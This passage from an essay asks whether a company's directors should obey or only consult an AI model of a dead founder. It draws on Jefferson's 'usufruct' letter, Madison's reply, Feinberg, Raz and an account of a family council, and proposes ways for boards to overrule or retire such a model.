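With present methods, keeping to the recorded views seems the safest of the three policies, mainly because people can check the result. The model could still describe how the founder might have changed, as long as it labels this as speculation. But a model that keeps to the record will grow more out of date, which matters more if the board has to obey it.

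### What do the living owe the dead?

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property without owning it. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that no law or public debt should last longer than that. If the same limit applied to a founder's authority over a company, Konosuke Matsushita's authority over Panasonic would have ended in 2008, 19 years after his death.

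Madison replied in 1790 that the dead also leave improvements, and that people who enjoy them can fairly inherit the debts that paid for them. He also warned that if every law expired on a fixed date, nobody could rely on property or contracts. His argument fits companies well, because successors inherit a founder's factories and reputation, and employees may have taken their jobs because the founder promised never to lay anyone off.

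Successors may also have duties to the founder. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that some of a person's interests survive them, so breaking a promise to someone after their death can wrong the person they were. People who doubt this can still value the practice of keeping such promises, since few people would make sacrifices for the future if they expected their successors to ignore every agreement.

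These are good reasons to keep particular commitments, but not to follow every instruction a model might produce. Someone who promises a dying founder to keep the company's training school open knows what they are agreeing to, whereas a promise to follow the founder's model covers an unlimited series of instructions that the founder never gave. Jefferson's objection is therefore stronger against a model than against a will. A will covers a fixed set of matters, and a court can sometimes change its terms, but a company can put every new question to a model for as long as it runs the model.

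### Consulting the model or obeying it

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. A model of a founder might pass this test on a narrow matter, such as which suppliers to trust, if its advice had turned out better than the managers' for years. Nobody has shown that one would pass it on kinds of decisions the founder never faced. Directors also have reasons that don't come from the founder, including their duties to the company and its present staff, so even a perfect prediction of the founder's wishes wouldn't be enough to give the model authority over them.

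Consulting the model requires much less of it. It can remind a board of a forgotten argument or a past mistake, and the directors can reject its advice, though that may be harder than it sounds. In *The Fifth Inheritance*, Annino (2026) draws on more than thirty years as an estates lawyer to imagine a family council that asks an AI model what their grandmother would have done. The model answers and the room goes quiet. For Annino, what matters then is "whether anyone feels free to disagree", rather than the accuracy of the answer. She notes that living founders can already overshadow their heirs so much that the heirs never learn to decide for themselves.

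Her scene is imaginary, but it fits the dark-room experiment in which newcomers deferred most to someone with an official title. A board could reduce the risk of deferring too readily to the model by having each director write down a view before anyone consults it. The board could also avoid rules that make the model's advice more like a command, such as requiring a two-thirds vote to depart from it.

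Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except a few kinds that its members endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A company could adapt this idea by keeping the archive and the model unchanged, so that nobody could quietly alter the founder's recorded views, while letting the directors overrule the model whenever they had better reasons. The directors could also follow Jefferson's deadline and retire the model after 19 years unless the people then in charge voted to keep it.
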